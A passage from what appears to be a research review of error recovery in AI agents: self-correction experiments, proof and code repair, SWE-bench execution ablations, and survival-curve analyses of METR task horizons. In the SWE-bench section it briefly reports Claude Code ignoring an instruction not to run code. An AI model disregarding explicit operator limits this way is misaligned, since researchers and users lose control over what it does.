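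Hindsight also biases annotators, who often know whether a run succeeded or can infer it from the final steps. They look for the error that explains a failed run, but may treat a similar step in a successful run as harmless exploration. Rahman and colleagues tried to limit this by judging each step on what the agent knew at the time. But annotators can identify a decisive error or lock-in only by looking at what happened afterwards.

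The recorded outcomes can also be wrong. *Beyond Final Code* (2025), a study of eight agents on SWE-bench, found a task on which every agent passed all the tests but the benchmark marked them all as failures. An annotator who trusted that result would look for a decisive error that didn't exist.

Zhao and colleagues left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, mostly because of technical faults. An agent stuck in a long repair is more likely to run out of time, so their data may miss some failed recoveries.

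*LEAF* (2026), an evaluation of robots controlled by AI agents, relies less on hindsight because a program logs errors and repairs as they happen. It reports clean successes separately from successes that followed a repair, which gives the share of successes that contain a correction.

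## Experiments that give or withhold feedback

Researchers can't tell from even a complete log of errors and repairs whether the repairs caused an agent's success, because agents correct more of their errors and also succeed more often when the task is easier or the model is stronger. To isolate the effect of feedback, they have run experiments that control what feedback a model gets. Feedback helped most on hard formal proofs, where a model trained to use a proof checker's error messages solved about twice as many problems as one that kept starting again. It made almost no difference on a sample of ordinary bug fixes, which agents completed nearly as often when they couldn't run the code.

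Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones and makes one error on each task. It corrects 90% of its errors on the easy tasks and 10% on the hard ones, and its success rates are also 90% and 10%. Suppose also that, within each group, correcting the error makes no difference to success. Across all 200 runs, the agent still succeeds in 82% of those where it corrected its error and only 18% of those where it didn't.

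*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) deals with part of this problem by comparing 19 agents on the same 500 bug fixes, which holds task difficulty constant. But the agents use 14 different models, and the runs that recover from errors may come from the stronger models.

Feedback can reveal that something is wrong, show where the error is, or suggest a repair. It can also simply prompt another try, which may succeed by luck. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed 51% of the time, so the second attempt alone could explain a rise from 30% to 51% after feedback. The usual control is resampling, which uses the same budget for fresh attempts. Resampling still needs a checker to pick out an attempt that works, so comparing repair with resampling measures what an error message adds to a plain pass or fail.

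### Models checking their own answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct themselves without outside help and sometimes became less accurate after trying. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) states the result more strongly, reporting that accuracy fell on every benchmark. It also says that Huang and colleagues put correction with outside help in a separate category, "self-correction with oracle feedback".

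An experiment can fall into that second category without it being obvious. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and on a second look it fixes six wrong answers but spoils nine right ones, so its score falls to 67. If the experimenter asks for a second look only when the first answer was wrong, the same model scores 76. The experimenter has used the answer key to find the errors, so the model only has to fix them.

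Kamoi and colleagues had attributed models' failure to correct themselves to difficulty detecting errors, and Tyen and colleagues to difficulty locating them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models overlook errors in their own text that they would recognise elsewhere. The experiment placed the same mistake either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, then let the model continue. The problems ranged from trivial sums to solutions with real errors that language models had made.

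The "blind spot" is the proportion by which accuracy falls when the mistake appears in the model's own text instead of the user's. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. With a blind spot of that size, a model that overcame 60% of a user's errors would overcome only 21% of the same errors in its own answer. The question and the mistake are the same in both cases, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

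Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. On school mathematics, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reached the right answer 91.6% of the time after an error in its own text and 88.9% after one in a user's text. This is good evidence that a model can check its own deductions, at least when the error is obvious on inspection.

Training seems to account for much of the difference. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction, are rare in the ordinary fine-tuning data Tsui examined but common in two large collections of reasoning examples. Further training on 5,306 such examples cut the blind spot of Llama 3.1 8B by 76%. On school mathematics, its accuracy after an error in its own text rose from under 3% to 36%. Over 98% of the new examples came from outside mathematics, so the model probably learned to check its work rather than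 more mathematics.

Adding the word "Wait" after a wrong answer had a similar effect with no training. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, nearly matching the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. However, the test contains only wrong answers, so "Wait" also works as a hint that something needs fixing. The test doesn't measure how many right answers models would abandon after the same hint.

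The blind spot also matters less for errors that models make naturally. Tsui took errors that models had made and missed, and presented them to the models as a user's errors. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to recognise many of the others wherever they appeared, in which case a habit of checking would not help.

Going back over its work may not be the best use of a model's effort. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025) gave models a fixed amount of computation to use in one of two ways. A model could backtrack, returning to an earlier point in one long answer to try something else, or it could write many separate answers and submit the best. Backtracking did better on Sudoku but worse on CountDown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, possibly because a wrong digit in Sudoku soon breaks a rule, while a poor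 first move in CountDown may give no sign of trouble until the end.

Using fixed examples of a search to teach the models to backtrack could lock them into a poor strategy. Reinforcement learning, which rewards results, then produced much larger gains in the models that could backtrack than in those that couldn't.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models do better on competition mathematics and programming when they make independent attempts than when each attempt builds on the previous answers. This is probably because models explore less after seeing what they have already tried. Starting over can work better than building on a failed answer when the model has no outside information about what went wrong.

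### Formal proofs with and without error messages

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. Its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows, and otherwise reports which line failed and why. Researchers can therefore give a model the same theorem with or without error messages, which changes the feedback without changing the logic.

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a complete Lean proof and revise it after reading the compiler's messages. They tested the models on MiniF2F, a set of 244 problems from high-school competitions. The larger model had 32 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt produced a valid proof. Two rounds of correction raised its score from 88.1% to 90.4%. On the harder PutnamBench, drawn from a university competition, the number of solved problems rose from 43 to 57 out of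 644.

These comparisons give the correcting model extra tries, because each attempt can now include three proofs. The table counts the proofs instead.

| Larger model on MiniF2F | Most proofs it could write | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts, no correction | 32 | 88.1% |
| 64 attempts, no correction | 64 | 89.8% |
| 32 attempts, two corrections each | 96 | 90.4% |
| 128 attempts, no correction | 128 | 90.5% |
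| 32 attempts, five corrections each | 192 | 92.7% |
| 8,192 attempts, no correction | 8,192 | 92.2% |

With two corrections, the model did about as well as it would have with the same number of fresh proofs, but the corrections took less text. The limit was 30,000 tokens for a fresh proof and 40,000 for an attempt with both corrections, so 32 corrected attempts could use less text than 64 fresh ones.

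Five corrections made a much clearer difference. The model scored half a percentage point higher than it had with 8,192 fresh attempts, while writing at most a fortieth as many proofs. That lead amounts to about one problem, so the main benefit was writing far fewer proofs.

Lin and colleagues also had the model revise its proofs without the compiler's error messages, and accuracy fell significantly. The model still had its failed proof and the same number of tries, so the drop came from the missing messages. Removing the reasoning behind the earlier attempts reduced accuracy less.

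Li, Tian and Wang (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Compile to Compress*. They gave every method the same number of proofs and retrained the larger Goedel model in two ways. One version learned from both complete proofs and repairs of failed ones. The control learned only from complete proofs and had nearly twice as many examples. The table shows how many of 660 PutnamBench problems each solved.

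| Version of the model | With 64 proofs | With 256 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, fresh proofs only | 32 | 41 |
| Retrained on complete proofs, fresh proofs only | 28 | 44 |
| Retrained on repairs, random mix of fresh proofs and repairs | 63 | 104 |
| Retrained on repairs, with a second model choosing what to try next | 63 | 110 |

Extra training alone brought almost no improvement, and extra attempts alone did not bring the original model close to the repairing one. With 256 proofs per problem, the repairing model also generated about half as much text as the original, although it had to process far more input.

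The original model may have started at a disadvantage. It solved 32 problems here with 64 proofs, whereas Lin and colleagues reported 43 problems with 32 proofs. The two teams used different versions of Lean, and retraining could have helped the model adapt to the newer one. But the control had the same chance to adapt and didn't improve, so adaptation probably explains little of the gain.

Repair helps only under certain conditions, which Li and colleagues work out. With *n* fresh proofs, each valid with probability *p*, the chance of solving a problem is

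1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Replacing some of the fresh proofs with repairs raises this chance only if a repair is more likely to work than a fresh proof. On easy problems it usually isn't, but on hard problems it can be, because a fresh proof almost never works.

The results by difficulty are consistent with this. Of 38 hard MiniF2F problems, fresh proofs solved four, repeated repair solved five, and a mixture chosen by the second model solved ten. Of 26 problems of medium difficulty, repair alone solved 16, while fresh proofs solved 20. These numbers are small, but the smaller model also solved more hard problems with repair (11 of 55) than with fresh proofs (six).

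A single repair helped little more than a second try. In a test on 477 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 277 with two fresh proofs and 284 with one fresh proof and one repair. The position of the error messages mattered more. The version that solved 284 saw each message beside the line that had failed, while a version with the same amount of training that saw all the messages at the end of the proof solved only 246. Much of the compiler's help seems to come from showing where an error is.

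Knowing where an error is doesn't guarantee a repair. On the hard problems, the larger model fixed only 0.34% of cases of its most common error, an unfinished part of the proof, and about 4% of cases of a rarer error, in which Lean fails to fill in a missing detail by itself. Most successes on these problems therefore came after many failed repairs.

### Repairing code or starting again

In programming, tests give a model the kind of feedback that the Lean compiler gives on proofs. In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed a method called Self-Debug and showed that models could find and fix bugs in their own code when they saw the results of running it. The feedback ranged from a simple error message to a trace of what the code did in each test.

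Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) then controlled for extra tries in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They gave Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 short programming problems and compared writing and repairing programs with writing the same total number of fresh ones. The gains from repair were often small and sometimes absent. GPT-4 did better when it started with more programs and repaired each fewer times. When it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, it solved 5% more problems than with 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and made ten repairs to each, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 fresh ones.

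The same researchers found that poor diagnosis limited the models' ability to repair code. When GPT-4 explained each bug before attempting a repair, 33.3% of its repaired programs passed the tests. When human programmers wrote the explanations instead, 52.6% passed. GPT-4 repaired the same broken programs in both cases, so the improvement came from better explanations. Weaker models also improved when a stronger model explained their bugs to them.

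Newer models benefit more from error messages. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven models on two sets of short Python problems and allowed up to four repairs. Every model improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 on the other set. For four of the models, Arimbur also compared repair with five fresh attempts on HumanEval.

| Model | Solved with up to four repairs | Solved with five fresh attempts |
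|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

Once the extra tries are accounted for, the benefit of repair shrinks to a few points or disappears. Its main advantage was again that it used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. The comparison isn't exact, because randomness was added to the fresh attempts to make them differ, but not to the repairs.

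Models fix errors more often when the error message shows what went wrong. They fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, which the message identifies, but only about 45% of those where the code ran and gave the wrong result. In a small trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of 50 competition problems at first and eight after repairs. It had trouble with the required input and output format, so some of the feedback may have clarified the task rather than corrected the model's reasoning.

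Both studies used short problems, which favours starting again. Suppose a long task has 20 stages, an agent gets each right 80% of the time, and a test after each stage shows whether it worked. The agent completes the whole task without an error only 1.2% of the time, or 2.3% of the time if it gets two full attempts. If it instead repeats any failed stage once, it succeeds 44% of the time and does only a fifth more work. It doesn't have to diagnose its errors to do this. Feedback during a long task is valuable partly because it lets an agent keep its correct work.

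### Agents that can't run their code

Models in these coding experiments saw results from the same tests that decided their score, but an agent fixing a real bug usually has to choose or write its own tests. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Goedel-Prover-V2's) measured how much agents gain from running code in that situation. The team gave three agents 200 bugs from SWE-bench and varied only their access to running code.

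| Agent and model | Set of 100 bugs | Fixed without running code | Fixed with free access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74 | 73 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13 | 14 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and for the two commercial agents they average 1.25 percentage points. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens when it didn't run code. At first, the researchers only told the agents not to run code and left out software that the projects needed, and Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction. When they blocked the commands on the Verified set, it still fixed 63 bugs, compared with 67 with free access. Running code may still have a modest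 benefit, since only one of the six comparisons was precise enough to rule out a difference of five points.

This result is evidence against the view that recovery multiplies what agents can do, but the tasks gave the agents few errors to recover from. The commercial agents finished 54% to 66% of cases with a single edit, and they nearly always found the right file without running anything. Under the recovery model, an agent that errs on 2% of productive steps completes a three-step task 94% of the time with no recovery and 99% of the time if it corrects 80% of its errors. On a 100-step task, the figures are 13% and 67%. The agents could also still read and search the code, so they lost only part of their feedback.

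The commercial agents' own tests were also poor at revealing errors. When these agents failed to fix a bug, the attempted fix had passed their tests in 81% to 100% of cases. An agent that misunderstands a bug can easily write a test that contains the same misunderstanding. By contrast, only 11% of OpenCode's failures had passed its own tests, so it usually had a sign that something was wrong but couldn't correct it.

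Too much feedback did some harm. OpenCode fixed more bugs when it was limited to one test run (14 and 17 on the two sets) than when it could run tests freely. With free access, test output filled its context window, and it submitted no fix for about half of the bugs.

If agents fail because they choose the wrong tests, better reasoning about those tests should help. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. Its system, DeskCheck, has a model work through what code will do before running it. With MiniMax-M3, the system fixed 68% of a sample of harder bugs. It fixed 53% without the explicit reasoning, even though it could still write and run tests.

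The researchers then restored the reasoning one stage at a time. The largest gain, from 61% to 68%, came when the model worked out inputs and expected results before writing its tests. They restored this stage last, so some of the gain may depend on the earlier stages. Still, the agents got more from the same kind of feedback when they had first worked out what to look for.

### Starting from a failed attempt

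Another way to test recovery is to begin a run after something has gone wrong. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a benchmark built from Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed. Five stronger models each started with the files and settings that the failed run had left behind. They completed 11.2% of the tasks on average, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark.

That comparison probably overstates the damage, because the tasks GPT-4o mini failed are harder than average and the 26.3% appears to cover the whole benchmark. If GPT-4o mini could do 8% of the tasks, and the stronger models could do all of those too, the stronger models would complete only about 20% of the remaining tasks from a clean start. The damage would then account for a fall from 20% to 11%.

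Comparisons within the benchmark avoid this problem. Letta gave the models the altered files alone, with a summary of the failed run, or with a full list of the run's actions. Models did worse with the summary than with the files alone, and worst with the full list. The record of what had gone wrong distracted or misled them, when it should have helped them find the error.

GPT-5 ranked first at recovery despite scoring only 20.2% on the original tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from first to third. *Recovery-Bench*, the conference paper on the same benchmark, concludes that resistance to misleading records is a distinct measure of an agent's performance, but changes in rank among five models are weak evidence for that. The models were also recovering from another agent's mistakes, which may differ from their own and, if Tsui's results carry over, may be easier for them to notice.

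An agent can also fail through no fault of its own, for instance when a service it relies on stops working. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find another route when this happens. The agent needs a new plan but doesn't have to admit a mistake, so it could do well on this test and still be poor at finding its own errors.

### Corrections from a second model at Meta

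*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback on real programming work at Meta. In the Wink system, a second model reads a coding agent's run every few steps. If it finds that the agent is going in circles, repeatedly misusing a tool or departing from the user's instructions, it adds advice to the text the agent is working from. Before Wink, about 29% of runs showed at least one of these problems.

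Agents recovered in 90.9% of runs where Wink intervened once and 79.1% of runs where it intervened more than once. There was no control group, so both figures include agents that would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues noticed cases in which the advice arrived after the agent had already fixed the problem. A language model judged whether an agent had recovered by checking that it made progress over the next 15 steps without repeating the problem, so an agent could count as recovered and still fail the task later.

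Effects were much smaller when the researchers used a control group. In one experiment, the second model looked for problems in every run but gave advice in only some of them. It found problems in 18.6% of checks in runs without advice and 15.1% in runs with advice, a reduction of about a fifth. Because the model checked both groups in the same way, the difference reflects the advice. The researchers treated thousands of checks from about 1,500 runs as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

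Wink also ran on half of the live traffic for 15 days. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. These averages include the many sessions in which Wink found nothing to correct. If only 29% of sessions had problems and engineers stepped in equally often in all sessions, a 4.2% overall reduction would mean about 14% fewer interventions in the sessions with problems. Engineers probably step in more often when something is wrong, so the true reduction in those sessions is likely to be smaller.

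Wink detects problems for the agent and suggests what to do about them, but the agent still has to act on the advice. The agent ignored it in 37% of the unsuccessful cases that the researchers examined, making this the most common reason for failure.

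## What the fall in success on longer tasks reveals about recovery

Some researchers have looked for signs of recovery without reading transcripts of runs, by measuring how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If agents get better at catching their mistakes as they work, a run that has gone well for an hour should be less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first. Success would then fall more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard rate implies. METR's data have this pattern, but it is poor evidence of recovery. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce it even if agents never corrected anything, and agents that corrected nearly all their errors might not produce it.

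### The Weibull curve

Ord's half-life model assumes a constant hazard rate. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail, has a standard curve that drops this assumption. The Weibull curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

P(success) = exp(−(*t* / *s*)^*k*)

The scale *s* is the length at which success has fallen to about 37%, and the shape *k* controls how the hazard rate changes with length. (Hamilton and Ord, whose work on this curve comes next, write λ for the scale.) The hazard rate is

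(*k* / *s*) · (*t* / *s*)^(*k* − 1)

When *k* is 1, the last factor equals 1 and the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The table compares three agents with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | Success if *k* = 1 | Success if *k* = 0.6 | Success if *k* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
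| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A low *k* helps on very long tasks but hurts on short ones, so it isn't simply a mark of a better agent.

### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that *k* was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people who attempted the same tasks. Hamilton took the gap as a sign that people correct errors better than AI agents do. On this reading, a person who gets through the early part of a task seldom fails later, while an agent that gets equally far still has a substantial risk of failing.

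The result changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February, he accepts that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with two parameters always fits at least as well as a special case with one.

Ord also notes that *k* stayed near 0.6 as models improved. Their horizons grew because the other parameter changed, which lowered the hazard throughout the task. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so he expected it to have a low, human-like *k*. But its estimated *k* was similar to other agents', and he suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to explain why.

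The Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's logistic curve, which was slightly ahead in Hamilton's comparison. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found similar results when it fitted each curve with one family of tasks left out and predicted the results on that family. The Weibull and most of the logistic versions had similar errors. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise.

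Curves that agree in the middle can differ greatly at high reliability. Suppose an agent has a 10-hour horizon and the Weibull and logistic curves are equally steep at that point.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 13 min | 8 min 42 s |
| Logistic, β = 0.83 | 1 h 53 min | 2 min 24 s |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 31 s |

The Weibull curve's 99% horizon here is about a fifth as long as the logistic curve's. In Ord's analysis, it is only a twentieth as long. He considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible in advance, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

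### Strong recovery with a constant hazard

If an agent with a constant hazard goes from correcting none of its errors to correcting 90% of them, it can finish tasks ten times as long. But *k* is still 1, because the agent is just as likely to recover late in a task as early on.

The same is true whatever the initial value of *k*. Correcting a fixed share *r* of errors multiplies the hazard by 1 − *r* throughout the task, which changes *s* but not *k*. The steady *k* that Ord noticed is therefore consistent with newer models being much better at recovery, or with their making fewer errors.

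Recovery changes *k* only if it becomes more or less effective during the task. An agent that writes good tests early in a project may catch more of its later mistakes, which would lower the hazard. The hazard can also rise if old mistakes become harder to undo as more work depends on them. Even a real fall in the hazard may not come from recovery, since an agent may make fewer errors as it gets to know a codebase.

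### Mixed difficulty

The hazard can also appear to fall when it is constant on every task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent and half are easy. Its chance of failing stays at 0.10 per minute of human time on a hard task and 0.01 on an easy one, and it never recovers from an error.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall | Pooled hazard per minute |
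|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.055 |
| 10 min | 37% | 90% | 64% | 0.036 |
| 30 min | 5% | 74% | 40% | 0.016 |
| 60 min | 0.2% | 55% | 28% | 0.010 |

The pooled hazard starts at 0.055, the average of the two rates. By minute 30, the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so almost every surviving run is on an easy one and the pooled hazard has fallen to about 0.016. Someone who assumed a constant hazard of 0.055 would expect 19% success on 30-minute tasks. If they saw 40%, they might conclude that the agent becomes more robust as it works.

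Demographers have known about this effect for decades. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, developed methods for populations whose members differ in how long they are likely to live. Frail people die sooner, leaving the hardier ones, so standard methods underestimate how fast each person ages. In survival analysis, "frailty" now means any hidden difference that affects an individual's hazard, and for AI agents these differences are between tasks.

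In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) applied the idea to released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. The rate could fall even with each prisoner's risk constant, if some have reformed and others have not. Those who have not reformed reoffend early, and the pooled rate then approaches that of the reformed group.

Vaupel and Zhang, in *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, proved an exact rule for this:

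change in pooled hazard = average change in individual hazards − variance of individual hazards

In the example, the hazard on each task is constant, and the variance of these hazards at the start is 0.045², or about 0.002. The pooled hazard therefore falls by about 0.002 per minute at first. It would still fall if the hazard on each task were rising by less than that.

A similar mixture could explain part of the gap between people and agents. Each AI's runs all come from one model, but METR's human attempts come from many professionals with different skills. Pooling strong and weak workers lowers *k*, as pooling easy and hard tasks does, even if no individual is unusually good at correcting errors.

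### How much METR's tasks differ

METR's tasks seem to differ widely in difficulty at the same length. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length. Success therefore also depends on something else about the task, such as whether it needs a skill the model lacks.

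In the extreme case, a model would solve each task either every time or never. The curve of success rate against task length would then show the share of tasks of each length that the model could do, and its slope would contain no information about the risk of failure during a run.

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) used a statistical model from educational testing to estimate the spread in task difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. The second figure is lower because hard tasks reduce the average success rate more than easy tasks raise it.

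The true spread in difficulty may be smaller. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model gave 80% horizons twice as long as METR's figures. The difference may be because METR estimated the human times for some tasks. If an estimate is too low, the task looks unusually hard for its length, and Moss's model treats that error as a difference in difficulty.

### Other ways to bend the curve

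Average difficulty may also rise unevenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. On a logarithmic time scale, the curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and rises roughly in a straight line elsewhere. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On task families left out of the fit, the curve predicted success better than a straight line on all 12 measures, though some differences were small.

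If a model's success rate stays flat over a range of task lengths, its hazard can appear to fall even if it never recovers from an error. Suppose a model solves 70% of two-minute tasks and 70% of 30-minute tasks because they are equally hard for it. A constant hazard would have to be 0.18 per minute to produce the first success rate and 0.012 per minute to produce the second. A survival curve fitted to both would therefore have a steeply falling hazard.

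This can't fully explain Hamilton's result. The flat stretch mainly affects models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models Nguyen and Fithian's curve nearly matches the straight line. But Hamilton found *k* below 1 for strong models too.

For those models, occasional failures on trivial tasks matter more. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The curve became much steeper because the data no longer included failures on tasks that the model should find easy. A model might fail such a task by misreading an instruction, which has little to do with how errors build up over several hours.

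Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Some long tasks are therefore recorded as short, and some short tasks as long, which makes success appear to depend less on length than it does. METR's rough correction for this noise cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% and raises its 80% horizon by 9%, which again makes the curve steeper. METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

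These distortions also make it hard to test the prediction that success will fall less steeply with task length as agents get better at long tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reanalyses METR's enlarged task set and finds a slope β of about 0.87 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6, which fits the prediction. But the strongest models are close to the limit of METR's tasks, none of which takes more than 30 hours. With few long tasks to constrain the curve, failures on easy tasks and errors in human times affect its slope more.

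### Different tasks and unknown failure times

METR's data record only whether a run succeeded, whereas a medical survival study records when each patient dies. The hazard "in the second hour" therefore comes from comparing success on one-hour tasks with success on different, two-hour tasks. Treating it as a hazard within a run assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task.

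*Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that METR's curve cannot establish whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant during a task. A Weibull curve with a fitted *k* below 1 could come from tasks with constant hazards that differ from one another, or from tasks on which the hazard falls, or even rises, during the work. The fitted *k* gives only a lower limit on the value within each task, provided that the range of difficulty is the same at every task length. More single runs on more tasks would make the curve more precise without removing the ambiguity. The paper adds that Ord noted in a 2025 footnote that averaging constant hazards would make the overall hazard appear to fall.

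*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* likewise treats its logistic curve as a convenient summary of success rates rather than a description of how reasoning fails. An exponential curve ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

### What repeated runs add

METR runs each model on most tasks several times, which helps separate mixed difficulty from a changing hazard. In the example with hard and easy tasks, the agent succeeds on 40% of 30-minute tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 16% of the time. Because some are much easier, both runs succeed 28% of the time, which is also the success rate for a single run on a 60-minute task.

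The match is no coincidence. With a constant hazard, completing a 30-minute task twice carries the same risk as completing a 60-minute task of the same difficulty once. More generally, if tasks differ in their level of hazard but share the same shape *k*, then

P(two runs both succeed at length *t*) = P(one run succeeds at length 2^(1/*k*) · *t*)

The hazard falls within tasks if the matching length is more than twice *t*, and rises if it is less.

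For ten leading models on METR's enlarged task set, the matching length was only 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. This gives values of *k* between about 1.3 and 2.8, and for nine of the ten models the 95% interval excluded a constant hazard. Once mixed difficulty is allowed for, the evidence points towards a rising hazard, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord concluded. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites another team, anonymous during peer review, that also found corrected values of *k* above 1.

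The result is fragile. When the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten intervals excluded a constant hazard. The method also assumes that runs of a task are independent, but runs launched together can fail together, for example because of a fault in shared computers, which would make the estimate of *k* too high. The firmer finding is that no reliable version of the analysis gave evidence of a falling hazard.

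### Following the same problem to different lengths

Repeated runs still can't show whether the start of a long task is as hard as a short one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* tested this directly with a multi-step calculation. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, it multiplied the current number by an entry from one list and added an entry from the other. A 24-step problem was identical to the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem.

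Qwen3-8B got all the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended at step 24, but in 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48. Accuracy on the shared steps was also lower for longer problems in three other experiments, one of them on a different model. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of coefficients, which may have made it harder to find the right entry.

Errors were also more likely in the second half of the long problem than in the first, at least on some problems. But when Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct number, its error rate returned to the level of a short problem. This resembles Serval's result, in which a model recovered after being reminded of the last correct number.

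These calculations show that a longer task can be harder from early on, which makes success fall faster with length even if nothing changes during the run. Agent tasks could have the same problem if longer ones begin with more files to read or longer instructions. The calculations involved no environment feedback, so they don't show how the hazard changes for an agent that can run tests.

### Data that could separate recovery from mixed difficulty

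The most useful addition would be checkpoints, fixed points during a task where a program records whether the work is still correct. In the example with hard and easy tasks, 63% of the surviving runs on a hard task would fail in every ten-minute interval, compared with 10% on an easy one. If the tasks were pooled, the share failing would still drop, from 36% in the first ten minutes to 25% in the next ten and 17% in the ten after that. Repeating each task many times would show that the drop came from mixing hard and easy tasks.

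| Data | What researchers could learn |
|---|---|
| One success or failure per task | How success falls across tasks, but not why |
| Repeated runs of each task | Whether mixed difficulty could explain the fall, under assumptions about how difficulty varies |
| Repeated runs with checkpoints | Whether the hazard changes during a given task |
| The same task at two lengths, with a shared checkpoint | Whether the shared part is equally hard in both |
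| A log of errors and repairs, with feedback withheld in some runs | Whether recovery causes the change |

In the terminal study that annotated failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, about a quarter of the way through the median run. This could mean that the risk of error falls as agents work, or that agents fail early on the hardest tasks. Distinguishing between these explanations requires repeated runs of the same tasks, as well as records of when errors happen.

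Even with checkpoints, researchers could not tell whether a falling hazard came from fewer errors or better recovery. To find out, they could give an agent the same long tasks with and without test results, and log each error and repair. If recovery were responsible, the agent would correct a growing share of its errors as it worked, and the hazard would fall less, or not at all, without the test results. If the fall came from mixing easy and hard tasks, the hazard on each task would stay flat in both conditions, and only the hazard pooled across tasks would fall.

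## Whether task horizons grew faster than error rates fell

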